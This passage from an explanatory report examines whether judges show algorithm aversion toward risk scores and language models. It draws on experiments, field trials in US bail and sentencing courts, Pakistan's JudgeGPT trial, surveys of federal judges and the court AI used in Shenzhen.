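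A small example shows how this works. One forecaster is always off by 6. Another is exactly right half the time and off by 12 the other half. Their average error is the same, and the variable forecaster's mean squared error is twice as high (72, compared with 36). Now suppose that the displeasure a person feels is the square root of the error:

- always off by 6: √6 = 2.45
- exact or off by 12: ½ × 0 + ½ × √12 = 1.73

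Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people favoured methods with more variable performance, all else being equal, and chose between methods by how likely each seemed to produce a near-perfect answer. Chicago Booth, the business school where the research took place, describes tasks in which an algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. As the tasks became less predictable, participants were more likely to use their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

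Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, tested a choice similar to the one in the example. He asked 501 people to predict the output of a "number machine" from three inputs, with a dollar bonus that fell by ten cents for each unit of error. Some saw a model that was always off by one, while others saw a model that was exact half the time and off by two otherwise. Both models earned the same on average and easily beat the participants, whose own predictions were off by 1.77. But only 36% chose the consistent model over their own prediction, compared with 51% for the variable one.

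People will give up some exact answers to avoid larger errors. In another of Dietvorst's experiments, 92% chose a model that was always off by one over a model that was exact in two trials out of ten and off by four or eight in the rest.

The 36-month example falls between these cases. With the square-root penalty, the judges' penalty is 2.85 and the model's is 2.45, so even a person with diminishing sensitivity would prefer the model. If the model added nine months instead of six, its average error and mean squared error would still be smaller than the judges', but its penalty would rise to 3.00 and the same person would prefer the judges. Diminishing sensitivity therefore lowers the bias people will accept in exchange for consistency, from 12 months under squared error to about 8.

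This may not carry over well to sentencing. A forecaster can enjoy being exactly right because the outcome becomes known, but nobody ever learns that 36 months was exactly right. Judges might feel something similar when a sentence matches their own view, though by that standard the model would seldom be perfect, while their own choice always would be. But a judge who regards anything from 24 to 48 months as acceptable would find the model's recommendation acceptable every time.

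The performance goal matters because people may ask whether an algorithm is good enough before they ask whether it beats the alternative. In a study that Chicago Booth describes, participants stuck with human forecasts even though they expected the algorithm to do better, because they had learned that it usually missed their goal. In the 36-month example, the judges come within three months 20% of the time and the model never does, but the model does better if the goal is to come within a year.

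A defendant who expects 42 months from the model and has a 69% chance of a shorter sentence from a judge may gamble on the judge without caring about accuracy. Dietvorst also suggests that people who make many predictions may care more about overall performance than people who receive a single prediction. If so, judges with hundreds of cases would value consistency more than defendants with one case, but he has not tested this.

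### What counts as an error when nobody knows the answer

Courts rarely learn what the right sentence was, so people's expectations of error may matter as much as their experience. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. On average, respondents thought that about one in four algorithmic decisions was wrong, but they would accept a much lower error rate. For predictions of reoffending, the gap between expected and acceptable error rates was about 20 percentage points. Respondents did not consistently expect or accept different error rates for human experts than for algorithms, so high standards alone do not show algorithm aversion.

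A model could still look wrong to a judge when an appeals court reverses a ruling, when the model disagrees with the judge's own view, or when it invents a citation.

A reversal on appeal is the most authoritative feedback a judge gets that a sentence was wrong. But it comes late, concerns one case and falls on a sentence that the judge chose to impose, so the judge may not blame the model. Appeals are also poor at catching a small, steady bias. Suppose an appeal court reduces only sentences that are more than a year too long. If every defendant appealed, it would reduce 16% of the judges' sentences in the 36-month example and none of the model's. The model could then gain a better reputation than it deserves. Appeals may work better against a legal error that the model repeats, because one reversal could cast doubt on every sentence that relied on it.

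Disagreement is much more common, and it can make a model look worse than it is. If the judges in the example form their own view before reading the recommendation of 42 months, the two will differ by more than a year in about 38% of cases, even though the model is never more than six months off. Most of the apparent error comes from the judges' own noise, so making the model more consistent would not remove it. This could lead judges to override good recommendations, but it would not be the effect Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015, which occurred in people who had seen a model miss a known answer.

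An invented citation is the error most likely to make a judge stop using the model, because it is wrong whatever sentence the defendant should receive. The judge could also discover it early, before seeing enough good work to weigh against it. Dropping the model would not necessarily be algorithm aversion in the narrow sense, though, since the judge might drop a clerk almost as readily for the same error.

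Recommending the same prison sentence every time does little to stop a judge from rejecting it over an error in the reasons. A model might recommend 36 months each time it is given the same file and still cite a false precedent in one version of its reasons. The judge may then reject the recommendation even though the sentence was right.

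## Why have judges overridden risk scores?

A judge who rejects a sound sentence because of one false citation has probably made a mistake, but most overrides are harder to classify. Some US courts have used risk scores for more than twenty years, and their judges often depart from the scores. These departures count as algorithm aversion only if the scores deserved more weight than the judges gave them.

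### When is an override a mistake?

Judges who know that a model is more accurate than they are should still sometimes depart from its recommendation. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 12 months and a model's have one of 6. Neither is too harsh or too lenient on average, and their errors are independent, so the judge is no more likely to be too harsh in the cases where the model is. The weight on the model that minimizes mean squared error is the judge's mean squared error as a share of the total, 144/(144 + 36) = 0.8. This is the same weight as for the model that always added six months, because mean squared error treats a spread of 6 months like a steady error of 6 months. The weighted average is more accurate than the model alone because their errors partly cancel out. A judge who leans towards 24 months and receives a recommendation of 36 should therefore impose 33.6.

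In this example, a judge who gives the model any weight between 0.6 and 1 sets better sentences than the model would alone, so judges can depart somewhat from a better adviser. The judge who moved only from 24 months to 27 gave the model too little weight.

The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. A judge and a language model that read the same file will probably make some of the same mistakes. If r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight for the recommendation becomes (144 − 72r)/(180 − 144r). At r = 0.5 this equals 1, so the judge's own view adds nothing and the judge should adopt the recommendation outright.

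A bail judge must either release or jail the defendant, so they can't compromise between the score's recommendation and their own. But a judge who gives the score most of the weight when estimating risk should still override it occasionally. Suppose a judge would jail anyone whose risk of missing court is above 30%, and a score puts a defendant's risk at 20%. If the judge gives the score a weight of 0.8 and their own estimate a weight of 0.2, they should override the score only if their own estimate is above 70%, since 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30.

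Judges may also override a risk score for reasons this calculation leaves out, even if they have never seen the score fail. They may know something about the defendant that the score does not take into account, or have an aim other than prediction, such as giving a young offender another chance. They may also fear being blamed if a defendant they release commits a serious crime, which can explain an override but does not justify it.

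### How far do scores move judges?

Judges who agree with a risk score might have made the same decision without it, so their rate of agreement is weak evidence of the score's influence. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured that influence directly. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores with judges. It tested the Public Safety Assessment at the first hearing after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to require cash bail. A fixed formula turns the assessment's scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge only in randomly selected cases.

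*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 1,891 cases. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where they saw it and 69.9% of the 943 where they did not. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, removing a little under a fifth of the disagreements. The share of defendants who had to post cash stayed at about 25%, so the score mainly affected which defendants had to pay, rather than how many.

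To find out whether the recommendations helped, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. One is to require cash from somebody who would have behaved well without it, and the other is to release somebody without cash bail who then misses court or commits a crime. Nobody can observe the first kind directly, because of the selective-labels problem, but random assignment offers a way round it. The error rate equals:

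share given cash bail + 2 × share released who misbehave − share who would misbehave if released

The error rate is the share of defendants asked for cash, plus twice the share who are released and misbehave, minus the share who would misbehave if released. Defendants who are released and misbehave count twice because each is an error and, if the other two shares are fixed, each also means that one more demand for cash fell on somebody who would have behaved. Only the share who would misbehave if released is unknown. It should be about the same in both groups because cases were assigned at random, so it cancels when we subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

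The recommendations did not significantly change judges' error rate. The score alone was less accurate than the judges, at least for missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it was too harsh. When judges saw the recommendation and overrode it, they chose the more lenient option in 162 of 232 cases. Most of these overrides were therefore probably not algorithm aversion, since that term applies only when the algorithm is at least as accurate as the human. But this conclusion treats harsh and lenient errors as equally bad. A court that would rather demand cash needlessly from several people than release one who commits a violent crime might still prefer the score.

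Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it too classified defendants less accurately than the judges did. Developers have since released much stronger models, but few other studies have compared a language model with judges based on what defendants later did.

Two other studies report how often judges overrode a score. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) covers sentencing in Virginia, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers bail in a large mid-Atlantic city.

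| Court | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, bail | Cash bail or release without it | 24.5% |
| Virginia, non-violent offenders | Probation or a shorter jail term | 56% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Detain | 54% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | All recommendations | 18% |

The recommendations still affected decisions. In the city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changes from release to detain. In Virginia, offenders who only just qualified for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who only just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. People just above and just below a cut-off are otherwise much alike, so the recommendation probably caused these differences.

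These judges both used and overrode the scores, so they don't seem to have been rejecting machine advice in general. They also had reason to welcome help. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that judges in large urban courts often have unmanageable caseloads and lack information and time.

### Do judges know something that the score leaves out?

In the mid-Atlantic city, the score uses facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. Judges also learn from the report they receive whether the defendant has a home and a telephone number, and the report may include a pretrial officer's warning, for instance that the defendant is threatening a witness. A judge who used this extra information well could do better than the score.

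Comparing judges with the score is difficult because judges differ in leniency as well as skill. A judge who releases more people may see a larger share of them miss court because they include riskier defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of them (20%) miss court or are arrested again. The method compares them with the 80 defendants who have the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of those (15%) would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge chose worse than the score would have. A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the score, and overrides it only out of leniency, will have the same result as the score.

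The judge in this example will have jailed some of the 80 low-scoring defendants, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this because judges' shifts assigned them to cases more or less at random. Among defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who failed, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. The extension was short because many judges already released nearly all low-scoring defendants. Without this extension, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the score.

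The city also suits the test because the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or get arrested again. A judge there cannot properly justify an override by saying the defendant deserved punishment.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and that judges' choices raised the failure rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery would have done at the same release rate, but this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The finding that most judges did worse than the score held under several other ways of estimating the missing outcomes, and it barely changed when the researchers gave more weight to serious crimes.

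Angelova and colleagues also estimate that releasing everybody would have lowered the failure rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. But judges released only 83% of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 people who came before them failed, compared with nearly 15 if everyone had been released. Total failures would therefore have risen slightly, in exchange for keeping thousands of people out of jail.

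The remaining 10% of judges beat the score, though they overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar records. A court that used a judge's override rate to measure algorithm aversion therefore could not tell from that rate whether the judge's overrides were mistakes.

The difference between the better and worse judges seems to lie in how they used information that the score left out. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered helped, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and more likely to release people whose reports contained an officer's warning,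 which is a stronger one. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges made more use of conditions such as drug treatment and supervision.

A survey of 28 of the judges fits this account. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, and less to race, than the others did. Years of experience and a law degree did not predict which judges did better, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The sample is small, and these comparisons do not show that asking about mental health makes a judge more accurate.

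By the law's standard in this city, most of the judges fit the broad definition of algorithm aversion, because they preferred their own judgement to a more accurate score. But their mistake looks more like overconfidence than distrust of a machine. The worse judges trailed the score by 3.5 points, and only 0.7 points came from how they usually treated the recorded facts. Most of the gap came from cases where they departed from their own habits, presumably because something about the defendant seemed important. A judge who reads a lot into a missing phone number would probably overrule a cautious colleague for the same reason.

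A language model could read both the officer's warning and the criminal record, so it would be harder to justify an override on the ground that the judge has information the model lacks. But judges still see things in a hearing that never reach the file, and some judges can evidently tell which of those things matter.

### When judges want something else

Sentencing has several legal aims, whereas bail in the mid-Atlantic city has only one. In Virginia, officials score drug, theft and fraud offenders on a worksheet, and a ticked box on the cover shows the judge that the total is low enough to recommend an alternative to the usual jail or prison term. The state wanted to divert a quarter of non-violent offenders this way. Judges followed only 44% of the recommendations.

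Judges were especially reluctant to follow the score when the offender was young. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 for having been to jail or prison five or more times as an adult. Young people do reoffend more, so the points make sense as a prediction, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they think the young are less to blame. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac find that young offenders received sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines.

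Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score's recommendation. The chance of going to jail or prison would have risen by 15 percentage points for offenders under 23, relative to older ones. It actually rose by 4. In the published version of the study (2024), they call judges' departures "suggestive of alternative objectives". A judge who is lenient with a high-scoring 20-year-old may agree that the offender is likely to be back in court, so the override isn't evidence that the judge distrusts the prediction.

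Some other departures are much harder to defend. Black offenders received sentences about 13% longer than other offenders with the same score and the same guideline sentence. This gap remained when Stevenson and Doleac also accounted for a second risk estimate, which they had built with race as an input.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a similar pattern in a study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges refused it disproportionately often for Black offenders. An override can therefore reflect a legitimate aim or prejudice, and the override rate does not distinguish between them.

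Ho argues that judges should have followed the tool more. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the tool and the judge both favoured an alternative to jail, compared with 25.7% when the tool favoured an alternative but the judge chose jail. This gap would support Ho's argument if jail had made people more likely to reoffend. But Stevenson and Doleac found that, for offenders near the cut-off, jail or prison reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The gap could instead mean that judges jailed the people who seemed most dangerous to them, having noticed risks that the tool missed.

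Virginia's score was also poor at predicting who would reoffend. It ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender only 58% of the time, not much better than guessing. Stevenson and Doleac's own machine-learning version managed 59%, so the designers had not missed an obvious improvement. The offenders who receive a score have fairly similar records, which makes them hard to tell apart. A judge who gave such a weak score little weight would be roughly in line with the formula for the best weight.

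Judges also did not make all of these decisions alone. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defence lawyers often agree the sentence in advance. The judge can reject such a deal but usually does not help write it. Some of the 56% may therefore be bargains in which the score played little part, and judges' attitudes to algorithms would not explain them.

### Who takes the blame?

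A judge may end up in the newspapers for releasing somebody who then commits a murder, but almost never for jailing somebody harmless, because nobody sees what that person would have done if released. This gives judges a reason to be too harsh, though a lenient recommendation might weaken that reason by letting them share the blame.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tested whether recommendations affect judges' decisions apart from the predictions behind them. Kentucky's bail judges already had access to each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, but it didn't change how it calculated risk. High-risk defendants didn't get this recommendation, so Albright could use them to account for other changes over time.

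Decisions without money bail became 50% more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this increase occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants close to the cut-off for high risk. It also raised them by about 15 percentage points among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could have learned almost nothing from the prediction in these cases.

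Albright argues that judges face less blame for a mistake when an official recommendation supported the decision. The evidence fits this explanation well, but it also fits others. Judges may infer from a recommendation what the state wants from them. They may also use it as an easy default when they have only minutes to decide. Either could make their decisions more lenient even if they never thought about blame.

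A more surprising result from Stevenson and Doleac also suggests that judges worry about blame. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders, which could only lengthen the recommended range of sentences. Yet the average sentence for rape then fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A low score may have given them a second opinion to cite if the public objected to a lenient sentence.

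Elections provide another test because they change how much judges have to fear from the public but not the quality of the score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the share of released defendants who failed changed little. Aversion to an algorithm's errors cannot easily explain this timing, since the score's errors would have been the same all year.

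Fear of blame cannot explain most overrides in Dane County, where judges who departed from the score were usually more lenient. It also cannot explain why judges in the mid-Atlantic city released more than half of the people recommended for detention. It better explains why those judges rejected 12% of release recommendations.

The direction of a recommendation may therefore matter as much as its source. A judge who already favours a sentence of 24 months may welcome a model that recommends the same. If the model recommends 36, the judge can impose 24 only by going against a written recommendation, and may adopt the longer sentence without thinking any better of the model.

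### A tool that judges ignored

Court records show that judges departed from a recommendation, but not whether they read it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a risk tool that courts there began using in 2020. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some did not know they were supposed to consult it, and one had no idea whether its recommendations would come by email.

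The most common complaint was that the tool did not help. After years of protest about racial bias, the state's sentencing commission had stopped showing judges a risk score. For low- and high-risk offenders, the tool now only recommended ordering more information, usually a background report. In many counties this report held little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant, and in others it already contained a different risk assessment. It could take 60 days, which some defendants would have to spend in jail.

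Many judges also raised objections that people usually call algorithm aversion. They worried about racial bias and about losing sight of the person in front of them, and one said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." But Pruss found that these concerns were secondary. Even judges who were enthusiastic about risk assessment in general dismissed this tool. Most of the judges interviewed wanted more data at sentencing, and more than half wanted better information, such as which treatments work best for people whose crimes involve drugs.

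Judges may not give their real reasons in interviews, since calling a tool useless may seem more respectable than admitting to feeling threatened by it. However, their complaints are specific and describe real defects, and the sentencing commission's own early analysis also found that the tool had made no difference. Many of Pennsylvania's judges would probably have ignored the same advice from a human assistant too.

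### Has anyone tested how judges react to a score's mistakes?

None of these studies varied how much judges knew about a score's errors, which a test of aversion in the narrow sense would require. The field evidence therefore shows that judges often override algorithms, sometimes making decisions less accurate, but not that they do so because they have seen an algorithm fail.

The decline in Virginia comes closest to what the narrow theory predicts. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, as we would expect if they had lost faith after seeing supposedly low-risk offenders return to court. But the score had little predictive power, so judges may have been learning this rather than showing aversion. Stevenson and Doleac take the decline as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite it as evidence against automation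 bias, since judges who relied on the scores blindly would have had no reason to stop. The decline is consistent with all three readings, so we cannot tell from it alone which is right.

Angelova and colleagues (2023) measured how judges reacted after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, though the study did not tie these arrests to the risk score. Over the next four shifts, the judges released 5.4 percentage points fewer of their other defendants, with release rates back to normal by the fourth shift. The change came mostly from judges rejecting recommendations to release low-risk people, and it was concentrated among defendants who were not white. Judges who generally outperformed the score showed no clear reaction.

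One bad outcome led judges to override good advice, but this may not have been algorithm aversion. The study did not separate cases in which the score had recommended release from cases in which a judge had released the defendant against its advice. The judge hearing the new case was also usually not the one who had released the defendant. The judges could have been reacting to an error by the score, an error by a colleague, or just a frightening crime. The quick recovery suggests fear more than a lasting loss of confidence in the score.

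The same city's courts are well suited to testing for algorithm aversion. Judges there see a risk score and, in about 8% of cases, a pretrial officer's recommendation to depart from it, in the same report. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who went on to fail. A court could show some judges failures after releases that the score had recommended, and show others equally serious failures after releases that an officer had recommended. If the first group then reduced its reliance on the score more than the second reduced its reliance on officers, that would be algorithm aversion in the narrow sense.

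## How do judges respond to language models?

Most of the evidence on judges and language models concerns whether judges use them and what they ask for. Much less of it concerns what judges do when a model proposes an outcome, because a language model usually produces nothing until someone types a question. Risk scores, by contrast, reach judges whether or not they want them, so researchers can count how often judges override them.

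### A chatbot for half of Pakistan's trial judges

The largest study is a randomised trial in Pakistan by Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026). Working with the country's judicial academy, they built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes before it answers. Footnotes link to the passages it found, so judges can check them. The trial's 1,559 judges, all volunteers, came from 118 courts and made up about half of the country's trial judges.

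The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. One got JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it, with six evening lectures and practical exercises. Another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group took only the general course. The table gives the average use per judge, compared with the control group.

| | Judges | Extra log-ins | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
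| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT about four times as much. Some of this use was practice for the course exercises, but the gap between the groups kept widening long after the three-week course ended. By week 40, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each, while those who took the general course had sent fewer than 50.

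Even 200 prompts in 40 weeks is fairly light use. The average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month, or more than 1,000 over that period, so 200 prompts is about one for every five cases.

Judges also became more favourable towards AI. About three months after the course, the researchers asked judges whether they supported using assistants such as GPT in their work. The control group averaged 3.5 on a four-point scale, and access to JudgeGPT raised this by about 0.2. There was little room for a larger increase because the volunteers were already so supportive. Even without access to JudgeGPT, 55% of the control group called themselves frequent users of generative AI. Targeted training raised that share by about 13 percentage points.

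These results are hard to reconcile with a strong general aversion to AI among the judges who took part. They are weaker evidence about aversion in the narrow sense, because the researchers did not record which judges had seen errors and so could not compare them with the rest. GPT-4 models make mistakes, and the judges probably noticed some of them over 40 weeks, yet they kept using the tool, though less often than at first.

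### Did the courts work better?

Pakistan's court records give the number of resolved cases for each district but not for each judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. The median share was about 20%. They estimate that a district with that share resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no trained judges, an increase of 6.3% over the average.

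That is a surprisingly large effect. If only the trained judges became faster, a 6.3% increase for the whole district means each of them resolved nearly a third more cases, with a tool they consulted about once for every five cases. One good draft can save hours, but the judges did not report spending less time on research or administration. Part of the increase may come from the second wave of judges, who got access in the autumn of 2024, before the year covered by the records ended.

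The comparison between districts is also not fully random. According to *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), the plan for the trial, 979 judges signed up in the first wave and the researchers randomly chose 487 of them to receive access. A district's share of trained judges therefore depended partly on how many had volunteered, and districts with many volunteers may have been improving anyway. The researchers compared each district with its own past and found no important differences between districts beforehand, which reduces but does not remove this concern. The evidence that judges used JudgeGPT is much stronger than the evidence that it cleared cases.

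There was no sign that appeals increased, as they might have if the faster decisions were worse. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1%, and the evidence for even that small fall is weak. Nobody yet knows how many of the decisions higher courts will reverse, because appeals in Pakistan take years.

The researchers also collected about 4,000 written opinions and had a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the course. The model chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers rated a sample separately, and their pooled assessments matched the model's choice 71% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. Still, a GPT model may be biased towards prose written with another GPT model's help, and the judges supplied the opinions themselves.

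### What the judges asked for

In the JudgeGPT chat logs, judges asked for information in nearly 60% of prompts, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, they had already decided on the conclusion and wanted help writing or editing the text. In another fifth, they left part of the substance to the model by asking it to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning or write an order with little guidance.

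Targeted training led judges to use language models more for summarising and improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where a model is more likely to invent something. It also made them more likely to reach a conclusion first and then have the model write it up.

Most of these uses are very different from receiving a recommendation of 36 months, because a judge who asks what counts as a valid confession, or who wants a paragraph tidied up, still decides the case alone. The trial therefore shows that these judges were willing to use a language model, but not that they would accept an outcome it recommended.

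The fifth of prompts that gave the model substantive work are closer to requests for a recommendation. If they were spread evenly, a judge with targeted training made about one such request a week. Some of those judges evidently chose to ask for the model's view on a decision, or at least its reasons for one. The published results do not show what they did with the answers, because a judge who copied the model's decision would look the same in the logs as one who read it and ruled the other way.

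### What American judges say they do

Judges in the United States report similar uses. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), and 112 replied. Of those, 62% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly. The judges most often mentioned using AI for legal research (30%) and reviewing documents (about 16%). They were more likely to use tools made for lawyers, such as the AI research features in Westlaw, than general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

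Judges were almost evenly split between optimism and concern about AI's effect on the judiciary. About a third allowed or encouraged staff to use AI, 20% prohibited it, 18% discouraged it without formally banning it, and 24% had no official policy.

The survey's response rate was 22%, so the true figures could be quite different. Either judges who are curious about AI or those who dislike it may have been more willing to reply. Jaitley and colleagues also found that judges who used AI at home tended to use it at work, so some of those who never use it in court may just not take up new software in general. Nearly half of the respondents said their court administration had not offered any training, and training mattered a great deal for use in Pakistan.

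Some judges use AI for more than research. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges trying it for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used a tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. None of these tasks requires the judge to accept or reject a proposed outcome.

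### Sceptical in words, less so in practice

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that measured how far 1,019 Americans who had worked in law or law enforcement followed a recommendation. Only about 29 of them (2.8%) had been judges. The researchers ran the experiments in October and November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the recommendations came from an unspecified "algorithm" or a facial recognition program.

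In the first experiment, participants read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers attributed the same estimate to an algorithm, to a judge with more than ten years' experience or to a survey of people like the participant. Participants gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. In nearly four-fifths of responses, participants gave their own estimate more weight than the advice, whatever its source.

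Participants' comments about the algorithm were a poor guide to how they had used it. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Another wrote that algorithms are good but gave this one no weight. These are only examples, but they fit the wider evidence that stated trust is a poor predictor of use. They are also a reason to interpret the federal survey cautiously, because a judge who expresses concern about AI may still rely on it.

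The third experiment is the most relevant to sentencing. A defendant with no criminal record had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The state guideline range was 5 to 15 years, but an adviser rated the defendant low-risk and recommended 2 years. The adviser was a probation officer, a prosecutor, an experienced judge or an algorithm developed by judges and computer scientists. Participants then chose a sentence.

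Participants stayed closest to the recommendation when it came from the probation officer or the prosecutor. They moved further from it when it came from the algorithm or the judge, by about the same amount for each. The result therefore looks like algorithm aversion when the algorithm is compared with the probation officer, but not when it is compared with the judge.

The leniency of the recommendation may partly explain the result. A prosecutor who asks for 2 years when the guidelines start at 5 is arguing against their usual interest, and people may find that persuasive. A judge or an algorithm has no such interest. The experiment did not include a harsh recommendation, so it cannot show whether people would follow an algorithm as readily if it recommended a longer sentence.

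In the remaining experiment, participants decided whether to issue a search warrant after a facial recognition program, an eyewitness or an anonymous informant had identified a suspect. They were about as willing to issue it when the source was the program as when it was the eyewitness, and slightly less willing when it was the informant.

Participants' occupations made no significant difference in any of the three experiments, though there were too few judges to analyse separately. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that these professionals do not exhibit algorithm aversion. That conclusion is fair for the broad sense of the term, but the study did not test the narrow sense, because no participant saw the algorithm make a mistake.

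### When the judge and the AI disagree

In Japan, citizens sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the verdict and the sentence. Like judges, they could one day receive an AI's recommendation on somebody else's case. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) ran two online experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants, to test whether people in this role would defer more to a judge or to an AI.

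Each participant read about a killing within a family. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband, either after years of violence from him or because she was fed up with him and his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she was dying of cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house. Participants learned that an experienced judge and an AI trained on a great deal of case law had received the same information, and that one recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

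The researchers expected people to side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, because a human would presumably understand them better. Whether the judge or the machine had recommended prison made no significant difference in either experiment. The mitigating circumstances had a large effect on ratings, which averaged 3.4 for the abused wife and 5.2 for the other wife, and 3.6 for the son with mitigating circumstances and 6.0 for the other son.

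Watamura and colleagues take this to mean that people may treat the two opinions as equals, but the results would fit equally well if people ignored both. Suppose a participant would choose 4 without advice. If the two recommendations each move them one point in opposite directions, the effects cancel out and the participant stays at 4. The participant also stays at 4 if neither recommendation has any influence. The experiments could have detected a preference for the judge or the AI, but they could not show whether either influenced participants.

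The main analysis excluded about half of the participants because they failed at least one question about the story. The remaining 787 and 860 people were enough to detect a fairly small preference. Watamura and colleagues describe an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues in which people acting as jurors in a robbery-homicide case did lean more towards human experts than AI in the more crucial decisions, when a heavier sentence was at issue. So it would be too strong to say that jurors don't care whether advice comes from a machine.

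### What courts let the model do

Courts have begun using language models faster than researchers have tested how judges react to them. The biggest system is in Shenzhen, in southern China. According to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, courts there had used it in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, two years after its launch. It began with civil and commercial cases and now also covers criminal ones. China's Supreme People's Court has added it to a national platform, which 23 courts have been trying out.

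The Shenzhen system summarises the facts and the points in dispute and suggests questions for the hearing. After the judge reaches a preliminary decision, the model drafts reasons to support it, and the judge revises them. A judge who uses the system this way has no recommended outcome to override, however many cases the system handles.

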